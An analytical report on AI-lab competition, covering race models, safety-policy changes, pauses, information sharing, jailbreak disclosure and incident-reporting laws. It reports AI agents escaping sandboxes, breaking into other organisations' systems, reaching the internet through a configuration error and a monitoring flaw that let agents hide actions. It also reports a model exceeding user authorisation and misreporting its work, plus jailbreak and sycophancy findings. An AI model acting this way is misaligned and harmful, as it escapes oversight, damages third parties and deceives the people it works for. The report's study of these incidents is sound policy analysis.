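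Temporary secrecy seems reasonable for new training methods. If followers need four to six months to catch up anyway, an embargo of about that length would preserve much of the reward for discovery. Publication afterwards would still help universities and smaller companies, and save slower followers from repeating the work. DeepMind's six-month rule would work this way if the papers reliably appeared when the six months ended.

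Some methods improve both safety and capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and to sell. A laboratory that shares such a method spreads the safety benefit but gives up a commercial advantage, so laboratories will often disagree about whether the method counts as safety information.

Longer secrecy may be justified where release could do serious harm and nobody could reverse it, as with the parameters of models with dangerous abilities and cheap methods of producing those abilities. Even then, secrecy may only last months before another developer finds the same method. A few months can still be valuable if, for example, software companies use them to fix flaws that a new model can exploit.

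## Does competition make laboratories cut safety?

A laboratory that spends six more weeks testing a model gives its rivals six more weeks to overtake it, and a typical lead lasts only about seven weeks. How strongly this tempts laboratories to cut safety depends on what they gain by being first, how much an accident would harm them, and what they know about one another.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

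*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the temptation to cut safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

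A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, enmity is probably best understood as the share of the prize they lose by coming second.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It would then win and expect to get about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

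s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.4, it chooses 0.5. The second team would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3, the same as if it lost (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and its expected payoff would be higher than the 0.36 it would get from losing.

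Every competitor in this model cares about avoiding disaster, but the leader still takes risks because a rival would overtake it if it were more cautious than its lead allows. A larger lead makes the race safer, and so does anything that reduces the loss from finishing second, such as an agreement to share profits.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the two most capable teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, that gap averages μ/(n + 1) for n teams. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so the larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

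Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
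| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Not knowing whether a risk would help them win makes teams careful. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the cases where it wins, which are about half of the total, and this would cancel out the gain.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks. This is dangerous only if a weak team wins, which requires every other team to be weak too. Adding teams can therefore reduce the risk when capability matters a lot. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. When every team's capability is public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are highly capable.

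This result would count against publishing what each laboratory can do, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less as m, the *decisiveness* of the race, rises. If one side is ahead by 0.2 after its precautions are subtracted from its score, it wins 55 per cent of the time when m = 1, 77 per cent when m = 6 and 98 per cent when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

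In a race that depends mostly on luck, a team gains very little by cutting corners. Public information helps in such a race, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and teams that learn they are close have less to gain from taking risks. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. The United States had been racing to close a gap that did not exist, although the example concerns the number of weapons rather than how carefully either country built them.

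Rankings already reveal much of what AI laboratories can do. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said on 30 November 2026 that it would also publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the competitive sensitivity. Publishing such figures should do little harm in an ordinary contest for customers, where leads are short and second place is still profitable. It could be more dangerous if laboratories came to believe that a small lead would decide the race permanently.

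Followers do not always take the larger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### What the race model leaves out

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, nobody competes again after the finish. AI companies release several models a year, and a company that releases one carelessly still has to find customers a few months later. This gives it a reason to protect its reputation that a team in a single race would not have.

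Their model also counts only the winner's precautions, although a laboratory can cause harm before it releases anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine races in which the loser's precautions matter too, and find that both sides become less careful, because each gives up speed for its own precautions but receives only part of the safety they provide. Correcting the model's assumption strengthens the race thesis.

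Safety and speed conflict less in practice than in the theoretical model, because some safety work also makes an AI system easier to sell. Independent testing before release fits the theoretical model better, because it takes time and customers may never notice the difference.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk instead falls on the unsafe developers themselves, while safe developers pay an extra cost and work more slowly. This 2019 model fits a fault that makes a company's customers leave, but Armstrong and colleagues' model better fits a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI model's help.

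Neither approach accounts separately for people outside the industry, who have no share in the prize and would want more safety than even a laboratory without rivals would choose.

### When rivals can see each other stop

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when companies would stop without an agreement.

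In one model, each of two companies keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop, after which it cannot start again. A company that has stopped still earns money from what it has already built. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 5 per cent but carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster. The company would continue whatever its rival did. If the gain later fell to 2 per cent and the risk rose to 3 per cent, each company would prefer to stop, but only if the other did too, because a company that stopped alone would lose business and still face the danger.

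If two competing companies can each see immediately when the other stops developing the technology, both stop once the risk outweighs the gain. One company can stop at that point knowing that its rival will notice and stop too, because pulling ahead would no longer be worth the risk. Competition still takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, though the difference is small in several of the cases that Fudenberg and Koh work out.

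The result changes if each company is slow to learn whether the other has stopped. Each may then continue because it cannot count on the other to respond in time, and both may race until disaster is certain. Learning sooner does not always help, because each would prefer to stop second, and a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting. Trust also matters, because a company that thinks its rival would never stop has no reason to stop first.

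Armstrong and colleagues warn that a laboratory can hurry when it knows a rival is only slightly behind. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for sharing information, which concerns a different fact: a laboratory can stop if it knows its rival has stopped. A system for checking whether a training run is under way could therefore make the race safer without disclosing how capable the next model is.

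Laboratories currently learn about each other's pauses mainly from announcements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A competitor relying on public statements might have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, companies race as if the danger did not exist, however large the catastrophe would be. The winner gains a large advantage, so the fear of coming second removes the benefit of waiting. A company that expects its rival to go ahead anyway also cannot escape a shared disaster by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies avoid this race only when one company's decision to stop changes what the other does.

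### Reasons for a competitor to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, but they also describe incentives to invest more. Customers may refuse to buy products they consider dangerous, courts may order compensation, and governments may punish carelessness. These incentives are weaker if customers cannot judge how safe a product is or if the harm falls on people other than the customers.

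The race model can show how much difference such incentives might make. Suppose that a company whose AI causes a disaster loses an extra 0.5 in damages and lost business that its rivals do not. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.53 instead of 0.2 and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its safety level to 0.33. It would then have a 33 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 67 per cent chance of losing 0.5, for an average gain of zero, the same as if it lost the race.

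This works because the company that caused the disaster bears the extra loss. A loss shared by all companies is a much weaker incentive to be careful. The original model already includes such a loss, since a disaster leaves everyone with 0, yet the leader still chooses 0.2. Shared losses mostly give a company a reason to worry about how careful its rivals are. For example, OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face also increased public concern about its competitors. Askell and colleagues therefore treat shared losses as making cooperation easier.

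Competition for employees may also encourage laboratories to adopt safety practices. Anthropic says it wants to start a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new employees who came because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

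This is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can be very valuable to a laboratory and can move easily. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he does not deny that commercial competition can also cause a race to the bottom. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence on others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to run both races at once, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best current practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about. A good practice can still improve safety, though, even if a company adopts it for a mistaken reason.

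### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that competition makes laboratories cut safety is in their own policies. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the unconditional promise (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

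This is close to the formula s = Δ/e, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The model can also be used to defend the change, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to a careless one. In the example with e = 0.4, a leader that raised its safety from 0.5 to 0.6 would lose to a team with a safety level just under 0.4, and the world would be less safe.

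However, any laboratory that considers itself the careful one can use this argument without having to prove that its rivals are worse. Unlike a conditional promise, an unconditional one also gave competitors a reason to believe, in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that Anthropic was the kind of company that would stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, has had a similar clause since April 2025 that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not significantly increase the overall risk of severe harm.

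These clauses show that both companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that either spent less on safety or released a model it would otherwise have kept back. A company that openly weakens a promise may also be more honest than one that would quietly break it.

Anthropic has since paid more attention to the pace of AI research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's roadmap of 19 October treats pace separately from the safety of individual models. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on pace by mid-January 2027.

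### Pauses and withheld models

Several laboratories slowed down in 2026 although no law required it, which a simple race to the bottom would not predict. Their decisions are weaker evidence than the protein-structure study described earlier, because that study compared scientists under more and less competitive pressure. Companies also announce their pauses but seldom disclose the tests they skipped, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are.

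Meta's case is the least informative. In September 2026, Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves. Companies also delay models that are not yet good enough to sell, and his statement alone is not enough to tell which reason applied here.

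OpenAI's pauses are better documented. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used to test it. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

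ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened the network restrictions and resumed training after 11 days.

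OpenAI says that this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It therefore paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same, whereas the race model would suggest that it would wait. But 11 days is short even compared with a seven-week lead, and OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. An agent that breaks into other people's systems exposes the company to lawsuits and embarrassment, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

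The pause is therefore good evidence that a laboratory will stop when its own systems threaten to harm it, but poor evidence about dangers that fall mostly on other people. It also does not show whether OpenAI had been careless because it was in a hurry. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. Such flaws could come from haste or from ordinary mistakes in complicated software.

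OpenAI also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done.

An agent that edits files without permission and then misreports what it did is dangerous, but it is also a bad assistant that a business would not want to buy. OpenAI's decision therefore fits the market view that customers reward safety, at least where they would notice its absence. Withholding a model that customers liked would have been stronger evidence of concern for the public.

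OpenAI's losses from the cancellation also seem to have been limited, because it could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after cancelling the previous version. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The release came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. This timing shows how closely the two companies compete, but it does not show that OpenAI shortened its tests.

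Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to an immediate danger to the company. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called this six-week delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to better protect its models' parameters against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models.

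Anthropic did this less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when one might expect new shareholders to press for speed. Amodei described the delays as costly. The company also had no obvious large lead, since OpenAI had just claimed to have overtaken it on one test. Anthropic therefore did more than a promise to pause only when well ahead would have required.

Anthropic may still expect to benefit from the delay. It markets itself as the careful laboratory, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay that called for laws to slow its competitors too. A reputation for caution is worth more if customers and recruits believe the company has given something up for it. The market view predicts this kind of self-interested restraint, and the public gains from it whatever the motive. But a delay of only six weeks does not show whether Anthropic would wait longer if a rival released a much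 better model in the meantime, which is the situation it had in mind when it changed its policy in February.

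## Do rival laboratories share what they learn about dangers?

A laboratory that discovers a danger can often fix it in its own systems without telling anyone. If it warns its rivals, they can avoid the same harm, but the laboratory may face embarrassment or a lawsuit, or lose an advantage over those that had not noticed the problem.

Suppose four laboratories each find one flaw a year that also affects the other three. A laboratory loses an expected 2 units from each flaw it never hears about, and 1 unit from warning the others about its own. Its warning saves the others 6 units in total but saves it nothing. If all four warn one another, each loses 1 unit, avoids losing 6 and comes out 5 ahead. However, a laboratory that kept quiet would still receive the others' warnings, and they could not tell whether it was hiding a flaw or had found none. Punishment can also remove the benefit of sharing.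 If half of all warnings led to a further loss of 10 units, for example through a ban or a lawsuit, a laboratory would lose 6 units on average by giving a warning, and the laboratories would gain nothing by exchanging them.

How much a laboratory stands to lose by sharing also depends on the kind of information. Threat reports, which describe how criminals or foreign governments misuse a model, are the easiest to publish because most of the blame falls on someone else. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists eight that OpenAI published between February 2024 and October 2025. A warning about a vulnerability shows others where a product is weak. Test results can attract customers or put them off, depending on how good they are. A safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, may be a selling point that a laboratory would lose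 if rivals had it too. Incidents are usually the most damaging to admit, because the harm has already happened and the victims may sue.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with the task of setting up a channel for safety information. Twenty months later, its members signed an information-sharing agreement, after their experts and lawyers had worked out what they could share and how to stay within antitrust law. In the meantime, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum made sure that the right researchers at other member companies heard about them.

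In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information in the agreement, as well as improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it did not give the number of warnings or an example of a flaw fixed as a result.

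Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. Outsiders therefore know that the companies have shared information, but not how much, or whether members withheld their worst discoveries. The agreement also has no separate category for incidents, although an accident caused by an agent might count as evidence of a dangerous capability. Some companies that need the information are excluded, because SpaceXAI and the Chinese laboratories are not members. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies.

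Members have found it easier to share information about rivals copying their models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about distillation by Chinese competitors. All three lose money to the copying, and none has to admit a failure. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, also gave a safety argument in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, telling Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies would want to stop the copying even if the copies were safe, so this exchange is weak evidence of whether they would share a warning that hurt them.

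A warning from Amazon, another Forum member, had more serious consequences. In June 2026, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a possible way around the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. According to a report posted by Rep. Liccardo's office, Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was and said it appeared to have triggered a government ban. Export controls led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions.

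Amazon develops competing models but also sells access to Anthropic's, so it had commercial reasons both to report the jailbreak and to keep quiet. Whatever Amazon's motive, every laboratory could see that it might have to withdraw its best product if someone reported a jailbreak. A laboratory that expects this has less reason to tell anyone about a jailbreak in its own model.

A common way of judging the severity of jailbreaks might help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale that combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Amazon and Anthropic endorsed the scale. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors would rate the same jailbreak similarly, and it invited comments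 until 21 December 2026.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and published the results on 27 August. Each gave the other access through its public developer API and relaxed some external safety filters so that the tests could show how the models themselves behaved.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A Claude-based agent invented difficult situations and played the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Claude then scored the behaviour, usually without being told which model had produced it. The scores for cooperation with misuse were averages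 over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, such as building a bomb or planning a terrorist attack, and a simple direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy. In the worst cases, a model first told a simulated user with delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions after the user ignored the advice.

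OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models in return. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on a test of whether they could be tricked into revealing a password hidden in their instructions. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to provoke invented facts, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and invented more.

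These comparisons are rough. One OpenAI test gave Claude an advantage because it used conversations that human testers had developed to defeat OpenAI's models. Anthropic could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work with that model. Claude also judged conversations that involved Claude. But Bowman and colleagues published results in which a competitor's model did better than Anthropic's, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

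The exercise's warnings came late. Customers had been using GPT-4o for more than a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results appeared. OpenAI also said that most of the problems Anthropic found matched its existing research priorities. The exercise was more useful as a check on what the companies say about their own models, because a rival has good reason to look for faults. It also required little disclosure, since neither company had to reveal how it trained its models. Testing models before release would be more valuable, but a laboratory would then have to show a competitor what it was about to launch.

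### Who may use Mythos, and who may talk about it?

Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model could discover and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and expected other developers to have similar models soon. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model so that they could repair their systems before that happened.

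Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. In October Anthropic moved the existing members into the most specialised of three access levels in a wider programme for security professionals.

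Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part in Glasswing even though they compete with Anthropic in AI. OpenAI and Meta were not among the named partners. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, about a month after Glasswing began. Two programmes can reach more defenders, but the same volunteers may also receive two reports of the same flaw.

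At first, confidentiality terms limited what partners could tell outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* said partners had asked for this protection because they worried that attackers would single them out. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May, letting partners share findings with other companies, regulators, the press and the public as long as they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office, credits a letter from the congressman with the change. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured.

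The project has passed on a great deal of information. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

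Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck compared the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed with its public ledger, which recorded only 202 as fixed. Many of those findings were minor or unchecked, so the comparison understates the project's usefulness. It still suggests that there are now too few people to act on warnings, at least for open-source software.

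### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026?

Five cases in which AI systems got into other organisations' computers tested whether laboratories would report their own accidents. The table gives the timing. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), and the dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). For the other cases, CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* and The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* give an approximate order of events, and a dash marks anything they don't specify.

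| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI later in July |
| Three test breaches (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | September or earlier | — | September | — |
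| Gemini case (Google) | — | — | Soon after OpenAI's disclosure | Google |
| Meta's case | — | — | Soon after OpenAI's disclosure | Meta |

In the best-documented case, the victim, Hugging Face, announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI might have disclosed the incident anyway, but it never had to decide whether to do so while nobody else knew.

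Anthropic, Google and Meta deserve credit for disclosing their own cases, but all three did so after OpenAI. OpenAI's admission may have prompted them to search their records. It also made disclosure less embarrassing, because a company could now present its accident as an industry-wide problem, and made concealment riskier, because another victim might come forward. These disclosures are therefore weaker evidence of openness than an unprompted first disclosure would have been.

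Anthropic's oldest breach may have gone unreported for more than three months. In August 2026, members of Congress wrote in a letter that the three breaches had happened without the company's knowledge (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). If the company did not know, the delay came from poor monitoring, and a promise to share would not have shortened it. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also published its own findings about harmful activity by both companies' models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

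Politicians mostly affected what happened after disclosure. The August letter included a request for Anthropic's logs, the detailed records of what its models had done. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had still not released them. The company had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breaches, and he replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

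OpenAI allowed more outside scrutiny of the Hugging Face case. On 26 August, Fortune reported that METR and Redwood Research had published their own reports on it alongside OpenAI's. Outside investigation is probably better than withholding logs or posting them online, because an independent investigator can read sensitive records and publish the conclusions.

### Legal duties and the Paris call

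Incident-reporting laws are meant to make disclosure mandatory. They differ in what they cover and how quickly a developer must report.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
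| The EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

OpenAI disclosed the incident well within California's deadline of 15 days after learning that its agents were responsible, but the law might not have required it to. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody and does modest damage might therefore not be covered. The EU's code fits the cases in the table better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity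 breaches.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also does nothing about incidents the company has not noticed. Anthropic would not have been late in reporting its April breach under such a rule. A law would have to require adequate monitoring to address unnoticed incidents.

Reports under these laws go to officials, but staff at other laboratories could act fastest to prevent a similar incident. From 2027, California is due to publish a yearly summary of reports that does not name companies. An annual summary is too slow to help a rival whose model may already have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats legal reporting and voluntary sharing as separate tools. It argues that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report, and that milder incidents and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels.

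The Forum has a stake in this argument, because its members would have to file the reports. But the example with four laboratories supports the Forum's point about penalties. A law could address both concerns by requiring reports of serious incidents and protecting companies from punishment merely for giving a warning. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

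Several proposals would extend reporting to near misses, where something went wrong but did no harm. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, suggested an international pilot in October 2026. He pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see failures. An Nvidia-led alliance of more than 120 technology organisations has proposed a confidential exchange called SAFE. It would notify affected organisations promptly and have independent governors, so that no single company could control its findings. In Congress, a planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

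Governments have also asked for more sharing between countries. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Union called for shared reporting of serious incidents (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*). The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. BetaKit reports that Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to give early warnings, allow some independent testing and disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their frontier models. They also agreed to shut systems down when necessary to stop a failure from spreading.

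The Paris call is broader than SB 53, because a company that keeps to it would give warnings before anyone had been hurt. But it is not clear how anyone would enforce it. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the American or Chinese government. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore end up publishing risks that their largest competitors do not disclose.

### Telling rivals without telling attackers

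Openness can also help attackers. If Anthropic had published all 530 serious flaws in May, attackers would have had instructions for the roughly 455 that were not known to be fixed. In the software industry, the finder usually tells the maintainer privately and publishes after 90 days or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first.

Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash for many unfixed flaws so that it could later prove what it had known. Each hash is a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. Laboratories could use the same method to record when they learned of an incident.

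A hash does not let anyone check a claim until the details are published. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures while withholding the evidence. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Outsiders have trouble telling whether secrecy is protecting users or a company's marketing.

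Delaying disclosure works less well for failures of AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue. The same agent may behave differently next time, and other laboratories may be running similar agents. Waiting 90 days for a fix would leave those laboratories exposed. A description of what to look for in their logs would help them immediately and usually be of limited use to an attacker.

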